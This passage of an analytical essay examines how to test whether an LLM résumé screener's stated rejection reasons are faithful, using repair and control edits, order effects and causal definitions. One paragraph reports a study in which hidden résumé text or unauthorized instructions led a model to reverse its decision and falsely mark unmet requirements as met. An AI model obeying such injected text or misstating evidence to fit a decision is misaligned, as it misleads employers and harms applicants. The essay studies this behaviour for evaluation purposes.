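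Because the test starts from a rejection, any change in the decision that happens by chance will favour the applicant. The baseline should therefore be a set of fresh runs of the original résumé, excluding the recorded rejection.

In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines traces the noise that remains at a temperature of zero mainly to how busy the server is. Servers process requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the computer adds numbers. Because computers round as they go, the order affects the total. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Such differences can change which word a model picks when two are almost equally likely.

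The amount of noise varies a lot between set-ups. Rastogi's models kept their original choice in all 1,264 unedited repeats. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two OpenAI models compare pairs of chatbot answers 50 times each at the default temperature. On average, 13.6% of a pair's verdicts differed from its most common one. Most pairs were fairly stable, but a few split almost evenly. A majority vote needed 11 runs on average to match the 50-run verdict with 95% probability. Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality and shuffled their order between runs, so résumé decisions may well be steadier. Decisions about applicants near the cutoff probably won't be, though, and those are the decisions that a single missing skill is most likely to change.

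A control edit tests whether any change to the résumé would have had the same effect. If the repair is "Wrote SQL queries for monthly sales reports", the control might be "Booked meeting rooms for monthly sales reviews", in the same place. If the twin instead omits a strength, the control should omit a neutral line.

Chen and Xiao's results show why this is necessary. They rewrote the résumés of 102 invented candidates by padding them, turning bullet points into prose, polishing the style or scrambling the layout, without changing anyone's qualifications. They then checked whether the same candidate in each pair still scored higher. Depending on the model, the outcome changed in 29% to 46% of comparisons. For one model, padding alone changed the outcome in 25%. These were small, fairly old models, and a fifth of the pairs were equally qualified, so a tiny change in score could change the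 outcome. A decision about one applicant well below the cutoff should be more stable, but the effect is still too large to ignore when the test consists of adding a sentence.

Suppose the model shortlists the original application in 2 of 20 runs, the control version in 4, and the version that mentions SQL in 17. Adding a sentence accounts for about 10 percentage points of the increase in the shortlisting rate, and the mention of SQL accounts for about 65.

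Making the same edit to another applicant shows whether the reason was specific to the applicant who received it. Suppose the model rejected two applicants, D and E, who both lack SQL and a degree, and it cited SQL for D and the degree for E. We can make two twins of each applicant, one with SQL added and one with a degree added. If the reasons are informative, D should gain more from SQL and E more from the degree. A screener with fixed weights, like Screener 1, would give both applicants the same gains. Both of its reasons could be true, but its choice of which gap to cite for which applicant would be arbitrary.

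Rastogi used a related control, adding the same sentences to the profile of a candidate the model hadn't mentioned. Because all the candidates appeared in one prompt, this also checked whether the position of the added text mattered.

### Judging the twins separately or side by side

The model should judge A and the twin separately. If it saw them together and had to pick the better one, the answer would be obvious, because the résumés are nearly identical and only the twin's lists SQL. Choosing the twin would show only that the model prefers SQL when everything else is equal, which could be true even if SQL had played no part in the original rejection.

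When a model compares two answers, it can also clearly prefer one even if they differ only slightly. Yagubyan's models regularly picked winners between answers whose average scores differed by only 0.19 or 0.36 points on a ten-point scale when the models rated them separately.

When the difference between the résumés is irrelevant to the job, the result depends heavily on whether the model is allowed to declare a tie. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) compared résumés with and without a section on community activities and interests. Seven of nine models declared a tie at least 94% of the time when they could. When they had to choose, they overwhelmingly picked whichever résumé came first. A control edit judged side by side would have the same problem, so it would be a poor baseline for the repair.

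Scoring each résumé in its own session avoids these problems. It also matches the conditions of the original decision if the model judged A alone. An oddly placed sentence might still look like an edit, but the model has no second copy to compare it with.

Some employers ask models to choose between applicants. If the model originally preferred B to A, the test should repeat that comparison with A's twin in A's place. It should use both presentation orders, because the direction of any order effect can't be assumed in advance. Two of the four models that Roy and colleagues tested picked the stronger of two résumés less than half the time when it came first, whereas one of Yagubyan's models favoured the first answer in 21 of 29 comparisons.

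*Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) ran each résumé comparison in both orders and averaged the results. Averaging removes the advantage of position, but the separate results are also worth keeping. A model that always picks the first résumé will show no preference on average, even though it hasn't compared the applicants.

For longer lists, the original and the twin can go into separate copies of the same list, among applicants of varying quality. Vohra and Ravikiran disguised their name comparisons in a similar way. When asked in an open question what these requests were for, the models described only 2% as tests of fairness or bias, a much smaller share than when the candidates differed only in name.

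## Does supplying what the model said was missing change its choice?

Rastogi ran the closest direct test of this so far, on six small open models. The candidates were films and people from a question-answering dataset, not job applicants. Each question came with short profiles of four or six candidates. The model picked one as its answer, then named another candidate it had ruled out and said what that candidate's profile lacked. Rastogi added the missing fact to the profile and asked the question again.

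### One film

One question was whether the director of *The Hole* (1960) or the director of *Nootrukku Nooru* died later. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, received profiles of six films and chose *Nootrukku Nooru*. Its stated reason for ruling out *The Hole in the Wall* (1921) was that the film's profile "does not mention the director's death".

Rastogi then put the question to the model five more times, each time in a fresh session:

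| Sentence added | Profile it was added to | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|
| The director died in 2010 | *The Hole in the Wall* | *The Hole in the Wall* |
| An irrelevant sentence of similar length | *The Hole in the Wall* | *Nootrukku Nooru* |
| The director died in 2010 | *The Subterraneans*, which the model hadn't mentioned | *Nootrukku Nooru* |
| An irrelevant sentence of similar length | *The Subterraneans* | *Nootrukku Nooru* |
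| None | None | *Nootrukku Nooru* |

Only adding the information the model had said was missing changed its choice, and the model cited the new sentence as its reason for switching. Adding the irrelevant sentence to the same profile did not change the choice, and the model again said that a death was missing.

Rastogi added false information to the profile, copying it from the profile of another film on the list and changing the title. This doesn't invalidate the test, because the model's objection was to the profile's contents, and the edited profile did include a director's death.

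So the stated reason passes here, but a fact can influence a model's choice without the model using it sensibly. The 1960 film in the question wasn't among the six options, and the model switched to a different film with a similar title.

### The results across all questions

Rastogi ran the full design on three sets of questions. Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B answered the first set, with four options, and the second, with six. Three other models answered the third set, with four options. Many questions dropped out because the dataset had no suitable sentence to insert or because an edit failed an automatic check. In the first set, 387 of 1,204 questions remained. Rastogi also excluded questions where the rejected candidate was the correct answer.

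The table compares two edits at a time and counts only the questions where their effects differed. In the first cell, "25 v 7" means that on 25 questions only the named fact moved the choice to the edited option, and on 7 questions only the irrelevant sentence did.

| Comparison | Original three models, four options | Three other models, four options | Original three models, six options |
|---|---|---|---|
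| Named fact v irrelevant sentence, both at the rejected option | 25 v 7 (p = 0.021) | 10 v 6 (p = 1.0) | 32 v 15 (p = 0.149) |
| Named fact v irrelevant sentence, both at an unmentioned option | 17 v 6 (p = 0.243) | 13 v 4 (p = 0.245) | 22 v 5 (p = 0.017) |
| Named fact at the rejected option v at an unmentioned one | 34 v 18 (p = 0.243) | 15 v 18 (p = 1.0) | 51 v 25 (p = 0.035) |
| Irrelevant sentence at the rejected option v at an unmentioned one | 19 v 9 (p = 0.349) | 11 v 9 (p = 1.0) | 36 v 9 (p = 0.0008) |

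A p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed if the two edits were equally effective. With twelve comparisons, one or two could easily look significant by chance, so Rastogi used Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by twelve, the next by eleven, and so on. The table shows the corrected p-values.

The 25 v 7 result is the best evidence that the stated reasons mattered. The odds ratio is 3.57 (25/7, 95% interval 1.54 to 8.26), and the result stays significant when any one of the three models is left out. But the effect is small, because adding the named fact changed the choice on only 18 more questions out of about 380 than adding the irrelevant sentence did, a difference of less than 5 percentage points.

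The other three models did not replicate the result. Their 10 to 6 split is in the same direction, but 16 questions are too few to tell a weaker effect from an unlucky sample. All three were versions of Qwen or built on it, so they weren't a very varied group.

Rastogi designed the experiment mainly to compare the named fact with the irrelevant sentence at the unmentioned option. If the date of the director's death matters to a model's choice, adding it should improve any film's chances, including films the model hadn't faulted for lacking it. In the original models' four-option set, this comparison had a p-value of 0.035 before correction and 0.243 after it. It passed with six options only because of Mistral-7B. Without that model, even the uncorrected p-value is 0.30. None of the three sets showed the named fact outperforming the irrelevant sentence at both the mentioned and unmentioned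 options.

### The effect of an irrelevant sentence

In the six-option set, an irrelevant sentence changed the model's choice more often when Rastogi put it in the rejected option's profile than when it went in the profile of an option the model hadn't mentioned. This is the strongest result, with a corrected p-value of 0.0008.

One likely explanation is that the rejected option was usually the runner-up. Before any edit, the models gave it an average probability of 14%, compared with 6% for the unmentioned option, so a small change may have been enough to make them choose it. Rastogi checked this on questions where the two options started with similar probabilities. The difference persisted, at 8 v 1, but almost all of those questions came from Llama-3.1-8B, and there were too few to settle the matter.

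The table also shows that the repair results would have been misleading without a control. With six options, an irrelevant sentence in the same place as the named fact moved the choice to the rejected option on at least 36 questions. The named fact did so on 17 more (32 minus 15), or at least 53. The irrelevant sentence therefore produced at least two-thirds as many switches as the named fact.

When a model scores each résumé separately, there is no runner-up, but an applicant just below the cutoff is in much the same position.

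### Was the control a fair match?

Some control sentences were very odd. The one in the film example described *The Hole in the Wall* as the 39th season of Chile's second football division. A model might ignore a sentence like that because it makes no sense, and respond to the repair partly because the repair reads more naturally.

Rastogi measured fluency by how predictable each sentence was to the models, and the repairs were considerably more fluent than the controls. In the one-third of questions where repairs and controls were closest in fluency, the odds ratio for the main result fell from 3.57 to 2.00, with an uncorrected p-value of 0.099. Some of this weakening is expected with a smaller sample, but the fall in the odds ratio itself is a reason for caution.

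The sentences differed in other ways too. About 28% of the repairs named another candidate on the list, compared with 4% of the controls. This didn't explain the result, because the odds ratio was higher, at 4.75, on the questions where neither sentence named another candidate. The controls were more likely to mention somebody's parents, and matching the sentences on that lowered the main odds ratio to 2.33, which was no longer significant.

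The repair could also have changed the correct answer. If the question is which director died later, a new date of death could be a good reason to switch, whatever the model had said before. Rastogi could check this directly for only a few questions. But in the original models' four-option set, the named fact had a larger advantage on the other questions (an odds ratio of 5.33) than on those where a new date might matter (2.25), so this doesn't seem to explain the effect.

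Rastogi concludes that these comparisons "bound an effect rather than establish one". That seems right to me about the effect's size, but three models switching 25 times to 7 is decent evidence that the content of the repair affected their choices. A résumé experiment could avoid most of these problems, since the experimenter can write two equally natural sentences about the same job.

### Reading the model's answer

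Rastogi measured each decision both by the option the model chose in its written reply and by the probability it gave each letter when asked to answer with a single letter.

The two measures sometimes disagreed. In the film example, the repair changed the written choice, but the probability of *The Hole in the Wall* rose only from 5.5% to 7.9%, and the irrelevant sentence raised it slightly more, to 8.9%. Across the three sets, the measures agreed in direction on all six comparisons between the named fact and the irrelevant sentence, but disagreed on four of the six comparisons between locations, including the one with the strongest result. Rastogi tested three explanations for the disagreement and found support for none.

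For a rejected applicant, the written decision is the one that counts, but an experimenter who also collects probabilities or scores should report both.

Even the written choice was hard to extract automatically. Rastogi used a parser, a set of text-matching rules, to find the chosen option in each reply. In 17.1% of the replies that Rastogi could check against an independent rule, the original version of the parser returned the option that the model had rejected. In the film example, one reply first chose *Nootrukku Nooru* and then explained why *The Hole in the Wall* was ruled out, but the parser recorded *The Hole in the Wall* as the choice.

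With that parser, six of the twelve comparisons would have remained significant after correction instead of four. The fixed parser agreed with the independent rule on all 10,038 replies checked. Another rule, meant to detect statements about someone's parents by looking for words such as "son", also matched "person" and "Johnson". It mislabelled 112 of 127 items.

A screening reply such as "I would shortlist this applicant if the résumé showed SQL" could easily cause the same kind of error. It's safer to have the model put its decision in a separate field and to read a sample of replies by hand.

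### When the missing fact was there all along

Nearly a third of the specific things that models named as missing in Rastogi's pilot were in the rejected profile. Asking for a reason more than tripled how often the models named something missing. The share of these errors was almost the same, 31.6% without prompting and 31.8% with it, so having to give a reason did not make the models' complaints noticeably less accurate in this small sample of three models and 40 questions.

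Models misread résumés too, at rates that depend heavily on the task. In *Detecting Soft Skills in ML Engineering Roles CVs* (2026), the best set-up, which used Gemini 3 Pro Preview, missed about a quarter of the soft skills that human readers had found. Soft skills are vague, so a model would probably be better at detecting a specific skill such as SQL.

Models can also make the opposite mistake and credit applicants with skills they don't have. Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from résumés and asked models to check whether each one was documented. DeepSeek-V4-Pro detected 87% of the removals and MiniMax-M3 detected 26%. This suggests that, of the two engineers who both lacked SQL, the model may have shortlisted the second because it misread the résumé as showing SQL experience. In that case there was no trade-off, and the model may have been applying its stated reason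 as consistently as it could.

Misdescriptions can also follow from the decision. In another experiment, Roy and colleagues gave models instructions on what to decide, either from unauthorized users or in text hidden in a résumé. In one case, a model that had marked the requirements as unmet switched to marking them as met and shortlisted the applicant, although the qualifications on the résumé hadn't changed. The justification had a new problem in all 93 comparisons where such pressure reversed the decision, but in only 8 of the 2,098 where the decision stayed the same. Some contrast is expected, because a decision reversed for no good reason is hard to justify accurately. Still, the result shows that a model's account of a résumé isn't always independent of the decision it is supposed to explain.

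### From films to résumés

Rastogi's percentages probably don't carry over to résumé screening. The models were small and old by 2026 standards, and the questions had correct answers, so adding a missing fact often gave the model no good reason to switch. On questions about the order of dates, adding the fact changed the choice only about one time in ten. A missing skill that an employer has asked for should matter more directly. Résumé tests still need a matched control and a check of both the complaint and the recorded decision against the text.

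No published study appears to have filled the gaps that a model cited in real or synthetic résumés. The nearest equivalent in a real screening task is *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), in which language models used synthetic patient records to decide whether patients were eligible for a clinical trial. When a model rejected a patient, a second model edited the record so that the stated reasons no longer applied, and a model-based check discarded faulty edits. The original model then judged the edited record.

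The results varied a lot between systems:

| System, all using GPT-4.1 | Rejections that became acceptances |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before the decision | 65.0% |
| TrialGPT, an existing trial-matching system | 61.1% |
| Standard matcher, asked to list every change needed | 57.7% |
| Standard matcher | 48.9% |
| An existing system that judges each criterion | 26.6% |

Even when the researchers asked the model for everything that would have to change, it still rejected the patient in about two out of five cases after those changes were made.

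Some of these failures were due to faulty edits. A clinician who reviewed a sample of the edits judged roughly 80% of them valid. Adjusting for this raised the top rate to 72.7% and lowered the bottom one to 24.1%, so the large gap between systems remained. The lowest rate may also be partly due to how the researchers extracted that system's reasons. They left out criteria that the record didn't address, and the model could have kept rejecting patients because of those.

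The study had no irrelevant edit as a control, so we don't know how many acceptances would have followed any change to the record. It also fixed all the stated problems at once, which tests whether the list was enough to explain the rejection rather than whether each item mattered. And strengths can make up for weaknesses much less in trial eligibility than in most hiring, since a patient normally has to meet every criterion. One unmentioned problem can keep a patient out even if all the stated reasons were true. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) also found this pattern in explanations of benefit and access-control decisions.

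Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, tested cited factors in newer models. They gave eight Claude, GPT and Gemini configurations 100 synthetic client profiles and asked them to choose a financial adviser for each client from a pool of 13 and name the three client details that most influenced the choice. They then replaced one detail at a time with a very different value. In a check on two Claude models, replacing the detail cited first changed the choice 61.5% of the time, compared with 43.8% for the second and 32.2% for the third. Replacing a detail with a similar value had less effect, which suggests that the models were responding to the content and not just to the edit.

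The experiment doesn't show what happens when a missing qualification is supplied, because the models gave reasons for choosing someone and the researchers altered details already in the profile. It does suggest that newer models' stated reasons can be informative about their choices, though far from complete. In 57.6% of the adviser responses, at least one detail the model hadn't cited had more effect than the weakest of the three it cited. That figure probably overstates how often this happens, because it compares the highest score among fifteen uncited details with the lowest among three cited ones, and each score came from only three runs.

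## Do models respond to one qualification when the rest of the résumé is fixed?

If a model would not have responded differently to an applicant who had SQL, the lack of SQL can't be the true reason for a rejection. Rastogi's repair test used films to check for this kind of response. With résumés, researchers have so far studied more generally how reliably models respond when one qualification changes and the rest stays the same. If a model seldom responds to such changes, we have reason to distrust its explanations even before testing them.

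### A rule that needs no weights

*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, by Jane Castleman and colleagues at Princeton University, uses pairs in which one applicant has every relevant qualification the other has, plus at least one more. This gives each pair an undisputed winner without anyone having to weigh one merit against another.

As with a twin, everything the two applicants share cancels out when their weighted sums are compared. If each extra qualification has a positive weight, the applicant with the extras scores higher, whatever the exact weights. The rule also works for strict requirements, because meeting one never hurts an applicant. But it can't rank applicants who each have something the other lacks, which probably describes most real pairs.

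Castleman and colleagues collected 186 job descriptions for 25 job titles, mostly in technology. For each description, a language model wrote a résumé that met exactly the listed requirements. It then made weaker versions by removing one to three required qualifications, and stronger versions by adding one to three preferred qualifications. Nine models compared the résumés in pairs, in random order. Each model wrote a sentence or two of justification, then chose one applicant or abstained if the two were equally qualified.

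The table shows how often five of the models picked the better applicant. The first figure in each pair is for résumés written by Claude Sonnet 4 and the second for résumés written by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Model | Released | One qualification changed | Three changed | Share of errors that were abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 87%, 93% | 99%, 99% | 93% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 83%, 90% | 98%, 99% | 90% |
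| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 50%, 59% | 86%, 97% | 93% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 44%, 50% | 76%, 88% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 64%, 67% | 73%, 81% | 35% |

With one changed qualification, Llama 3.3 70B was right no more than half the time, the rate expected from a model that guessed and never abstained. It wasn't guessing, though, because nearly all its errors were abstentions, and across all the pairs it chose the weaker applicant only about once in fifty. Llama 3.1 8B scored higher with one changed qualification but chose the weaker applicant about once in six.

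The abstentions are the more interesting errors for testing stated reasons, because a model that abstains has rated two applicants as equally qualified even though one has a qualification the other lacks. If the model then rejected someone for lacking that qualification, we would have good reason to doubt the stated reason. The larger and newer models wrongly abstained less often. All nine models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones probably do better.

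Some of the responses counted as errors may be reasonable. In one pair, the extra qualification was a technical degree "or equivalent practical experience". Seven of eight models abstained when comparing an applicant with a computer science degree to one who listed no education, which is defensible if experience counts as a substitute. The stronger résumé also didn't always contain everything in the weaker one. In a sample pair that Castleman and colleagues print, the stronger product manager's résumé adds a computer science degree and experience with AI translation tools but omits a business degree and a line about managing budgets and service agreements, so some employers would prefer the "weaker" applicant.

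Accuracy fell by an average of 9 percentage points when the researchers edited real résumés from Reddit. Some models were also very sensitive to the prompt's wording. A reworded version cut Gemma 3 12B's accuracy from 96% to 69%, while GPT-5 stayed at 94%.

The models also judged pairs that differed only in wording and in signs of race or gender, where the right answer was to abstain. For software engineering jobs, Gemini 2.5 Pro abstained 99% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B only 18%. The false claims of "better formatting" mentioned earlier came from pairs like these. The researchers prompted the models to give the justification before the decision, so the models weren't defending a choice they had already stated. The researchers noticed the false claims while reading outputs and didn't count them, so we don't know how common they were.

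### Fifteen versions of each applicant

Roy and colleagues used a similar method in November 2026 to build the résumés for their comparison of decision interfaces. For each of 14 jobs in India, from backend engineer to orthopaedic surgeon, they had GPT-5.6 write a résumé for an applicant who met every requirement. They then selected three required and three preferred qualifications for each job. They made seven versions of the résumé by removing every possible combination of the required qualifications, and seven more by adding every possible combination of the preferred ones. With the original, that makes 15 versions per job and 210 in all.

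Four models judged each version 20 times. MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra are newer than anything that Castleman and colleagues tested, while GPT-oss-120b came out in August 2025. The table shows the share of jobs in which removing one requirement lowered the model's average judgement, for three of the six interfaces:

| Model | Shortlist or reject | Grade from 1 to 5 | Score from 0 to 100 |
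|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 7% | 64% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50% | 93% | 79% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0% | 43% | 79% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 71% | 79% | 100% |

Scores changed much more often than shortlisting decisions. MiniMax-M3's average score for the backend engineer was 72.0. It fell to 59.5 when the researchers removed three required qualifications from the résumé and rose to 81.2 when they instead added three preferred ones. The model shortlisted every version every time.

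The score column looks a little better than it should because any fall in the average score counted, however small. Even if a qualification made no difference, random variation would lower the average score in perhaps half the jobs. A shortlisting rate is less likely to fall by chance because it can stay at exactly 100% for both versions.

The effect of removing a qualification varied a lot between models. For a mid-level backend engineer, removing SQL lowered GPT-oss-120b's score by 19.6 points, MiniMax-M3's by 7.7, and the other two models' by 3.9 each. Removing automated testing, which was also a requirement, lowered GPT-oss-120b's score by 3.7 points and MiniMax-M3's by 1.7, and slightly raised the other two models' scores. Roy and colleagues give no margins of error for these estimates, so the rises may be noise. The same complaint about the same résumé could therefore explain one model's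 score well and another's poorly.

Even when the researchers highlighted the single edit in a pair of résumés, human experts agreed with the intended order in only 79.6% of 186 judgements. A model's failure to respond to one of these edits may therefore sometimes match a reasonable person's judgement.

### Noticing what is missing

A model can give an applicant a lower score without detecting that a qualification is missing, because nothing in the résumé added those points. But it has to detect that the qualification is missing to give that as a reason.

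In Roy and colleagues' checklist test, all four models reliably recognized the preferred qualifications the researchers had added. But MiniMax-M3 detected only 26% of the requirements they had removed, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro detected 87%. MiniMax-M3's score still fell in 13 of the 14 jobs when all three requirements were missing, so it seems to have responded to changes in its scoring that it usually failed to report when asked directly.

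Models have the same difficulty with medical records. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) took accurate notes of medical consultations and removed, added or altered a fact. Models judged the notes against a transcript of the consultation. Across eight ways of setting up the task, they scored the faulty note below the accurate one 79% to 94% of the time when a fact had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when one was missing. Guessing would give 50%. Listing the facts in the transcript and checking for each one helped, but the better of two such methods still flagged only 37% of the notes with omissions.

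A single missing skill may be especially hard for models to notice. *AbsenceBench* (2025), which tests whether models can identify text cut from a document, found that they did worse when there were fewer cuts. Marking the gaps with placeholders helped substantially, but a résumé has no placeholder for a missing skill such as SQL.

This explains only part of MiniMax-M3's result, because the checklist specified exactly what to look for. The model may have inferred the missing skills from the rest of the résumé, since most backend engineers know some SQL. A repair edit is probably more informative than a removal. If adding a missing skill doesn't change the decision, the skill probably didn't matter much to it, whereas after a removal the model may still be assuming that the applicant has the skill.

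### Which résumé comes first

When a model chooses between two applicants, the order in which it reads them can matter more than a qualification. Roy and colleagues tested four models, and all of them picked the stronger résumé more often when it came second. Nemotron-3-Ultra did so 58% more often and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 45% more often. Only these two models picked the stronger résumé less than half the time when it came first. The researchers conclude that the weaker applicant was then more likely to win, but the models could also declare a tie, which might partly explain these low rates. In lists of four, the strongest résumé did best when it came last.

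Other researchers have found the opposite. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) had 22 older models choose between similarly qualified applicants in 70 professions. The models picked the first applicant 63.5% of the time, and 21 of the 22 significantly favoured the first applicant. The newer models that Vohra and Ravikiran tested also favoured applicants at the top of the list, but only slightly.

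The quality of the applicants might explain the conflict. In *Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025), three small models tended to favour the first résumé when both were strong and the second when both were weaker. Rozado prompted for CVs that covered achievements and job performance, which may have made those applicants look fairly strong. Many of the applicants in Roy and colleagues' study only just met the requirements or fell short of them. This explanation is a guess, because the models and prompts also differed.

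Yin and colleagues show that an order effect can hide a real preference, which is more harmful than only breaking ties. At a temperature of zero, their models often picked whichever option was in a particular position. The researchers then raised the temperature so that the choices varied, and repeated each comparison many times in both orders. In one such case, a model chose one résumé 1.5 times as often as the other.

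Suppose a screener adds 6 points to a résumé's score for SQL and 10 points for being read second. Before the points for order, applicant A scores 60 without SQL, and the twin scores 66 with it. If the twin is read second, it wins 76 to 60. If A is read second, A wins 70 to 66. The screener picks the second résumé both times, so its choices show no effect of SQL even though SQL raises the score.

The advantage of direct comparison is that it can reveal differences too small to show up in separate scores. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 scored answers from language models on a scale from 0 to 100. It used only about 20 different values, so two-thirds of pairs tied. Among 3,662 tied pairs in which one answer was better by the study's reference measure, a direct comparison identified the better one 78.5% of the time.

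Direct comparison also magnifies differences that shouldn't matter. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) added distracting features to the answers models judged. This reversed about 35% of preferences in direct comparisons but only 9% when the models scored each answer separately. Similarly, Rozado found that models choosing between two CVs picked the one with a woman's name 56.9% of the time, but their separate ratings of men and women barely differed. This is another reason to score the original and the twin separately, even if that misses some small effects.

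### From sensitivity to a particular reason

Most of these models usually respond to a qualification in the expected direction, at least when they give a score. A model's explanation that it marked an applicant down for lacking SQL is therefore plausible. But removing one requirement didn't lower Nemotron-3-Ultra's shortlisting rate in any of the 14 jobs. If it rejected a similar applicant and its explanation was that a single missing requirement had decided the matter, we should be sceptical, although one requirement could still be decisive for an applicant closer to the cutoff.

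But none of these experiments tested a reason a model had given for a rejection. Castleman and colleagues chose the qualifications at random from the job description, and Roy and colleagues chose theirs before any model had judged the applicants. A model can respond strongly to SQL in general and still be wrong to cite the lack of it as the reason for a particular rejection. For example, if SQL added 20 points, an applicant who was 40 points below the cutoff would still be rejected.

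A model can also respond to both qualifications and irrelevant details. Chen and Xiao's most accurate set-up, which used Llama 3.1 8B, gave the stronger of two applicants the higher score 78% of the time, but changes in presentation alone altered 30% of its comparisons.

An experimenter could fairly easily use Roy and colleagues' résumés to test stated reasons, because the researchers made every combination of removals. For each removed qualification, a weakened résumé already has a twin that restores only that one. Suppose GPT-oss-120b rejects the version of the backend engineer's résumé that lacks both SQL and automated testing, and gives the missing SQL as the decisive reason. The twin is the version that lacks only automated testing. The experimenter would need to ask the models for their reasons, keep the rejections where the stated reason is one of the removed qualifications, and write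 the control edits.

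## When does an unchanged decision leave the stated reason standing?

Suppose GPT-oss-120b also rejects the backend engineer's twin, which has SQL but still lacks automated testing. The stated reason may have been false. But SQL may also have raised the score too little to reach the cutoff, or the missing testing experience alone may have been enough for a rejection. An experiment across many applicants can also be too small to detect a real effect.

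### Distance from the cutoff

A yes-or-no decision hides any change in the model's assessment that doesn't cross the cutoff. When Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications, Nemotron-3-Ultra's average score fell in all 14 jobs, but its shortlisting rate fell in only two. Adding three preferred qualifications raised GPT-oss-120b's score in all 14 jobs but didn't raise its shortlisting rate in any, probably because the model was already shortlisting most of these applicants.

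How much a repair changes the shortlisting rate therefore depends on where the applicant starts. Suppose SQL is worth 6 points, the cutoff is 65, and a model's scores vary from run to run in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points. The chance of being shortlisted is then

Φ((average score − 65) / 3)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value.

| Average score without SQL | Shortlisted without SQL | Shortlisted with SQL | Increase in points |
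|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | under 0.1% | 9% | 9 |
| 60 | 5% | 63% | 58 |
| 62 | 16% | 84% | 68 |
| 72 | 99% | over 99.9% | 1 |

SQL has the same weight in every row, but an experimenter who tested only the first and last applicants might conclude that the model gave it little weight.

Economists have the same problem when they audit human employers. Kline and Walters (2019) point out in *Audits as Evidence* that audits probably miss many discriminating employers because those employers wouldn't have called any of the fictitious applicants, whatever their race.

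The strength of the résumés can also create differences between groups that have nothing to do with discrimination. Neumark (2012), in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, explains a critique by the economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman. Suppose two groups are equally productive on average, but one varies more in qualities that a résumé doesn't show. If the résumés are weak, employers will want only applicants who are exceptional in those hidden qualities, and the more variable group has more of them. If the résumés are strong, employers need only avoid applicants with serious hidden weaknesses, and the more variable group is at a disadvantage because it has more of those too.

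An edit that made a model's scores more erratic could mislead us in a similar way. An applicant averaging 55 passes in fewer than one in a thousand runs when the standard deviation is 3, but in about one in twenty when it is 6. The shortlisting rate would rise even though the edit had not raised the average score. We could detect this by using an equally disruptive control edit or by recording the scores.

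### Two gaps, each enough for a rejection

Suppose a new applicant, also called C, scores 55, and the cutoff is still 65. SQL would add 6 points and testing experience would add 5.

| C's résumé | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Neither SQL nor testing | 55 | Rejected |
| SQL added | 61 | Rejected |
| Testing added | 60 | Rejected |
| Both added | 66 | Shortlisted |

Tested one at a time, neither gap seems to matter. Yet repairing both gets C through, so they can't both be irrelevant.

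This is an overdetermined rejection, and we can describe each gap's part in it in terms of necessary, sufficient and contributing causes.

A cause is necessary if the outcome wouldn't have happened without it. Lawyers call this a but-for cause. Neither C's lack of SQL nor C's lack of testing is a but-for cause of the rejection, because C would still have been rejected with either one alone. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) notes that, in general, when an outcome is overdetermined by two separate sets of causes, each sufficient for it, no member of either set is a but-for cause.

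A cause is sufficient if it guarantees the outcome. Adding testing experience alone raises C's score only to 60, so the lack of SQL is enough for a rejection given the rest of the résumé. When we call a gap sufficient, we have to say what else is allowed to change. If C had also led a project, and leadership was worth 9 points, C would score 69 with testing experience and pass without SQL.

The philosopher John Mackie proposed defining a contributing cause as an insufficient but non-redundant part of a set of conditions that is itself unnecessary but sufficient for the effect. *Generating Decision Structures and Causal Explanations for Decision Making* (2013) applies this definition to business decisions. For C, one such set is "no SQL, and an otherwise modest résumé". Lacking SQL is insufficient because stronger applicants pass without it. It is non-redundant because an otherwise modest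 résumé that included SQL wouldn't guarantee rejection. The whole set is unnecessary because a modest résumé with no testing experience would also have been rejected.

The stated reason is true if it means that lacking SQL counted against C, but false if it means that C would have passed with SQL.

Applicant F has the same two gaps but scores 62. Adding SQL raises F's score to 68 and adding testing raises it to 67, so either repair is enough. Each gap is necessary for the rejection, and neither is sufficient. Both of F's reasons would therefore pass a repair test, while both of C's would fail it. Confusingly, Asher, Paul and Russell (2020), in *Fair and Adequate Explanations*, use "overdetermined" for decisions like F's, which two or more separate changes would each reverse.

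*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020), a paper on explainable AI, measures how necessary a feature is by changing that feature alone and counting how often the output changes. It measures how sufficient the feature is by holding it fixed, varying everything else and counting how often the output stays the same.

Necessity and sufficiency scores are best kept separate. *Spatial Reasoning via Modality Switching Between Language and Symbolic Representations* (2026) tests whether the sentences a model cites as evidence are enough to reproduce its answer and whether the model stops answering without them, then averages the two results. If we did this for our applicants' lack of SQL, allowing only the two gaps to change, C would score 0 for necessity and 1 for sufficiency, and F would score the reverse. Both would average 0.5, even though fixing the SQL gap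 gets F through and leaves C rejected.

The words can also refer to the missing qualification instead of the gap. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) calls an absent feature a sufficient reason if its presence would change the decision. In that usage, saying that SQL is a sufficient reason for F to be shortlisted means the same as saying that lacking SQL was necessary for F's rejection.

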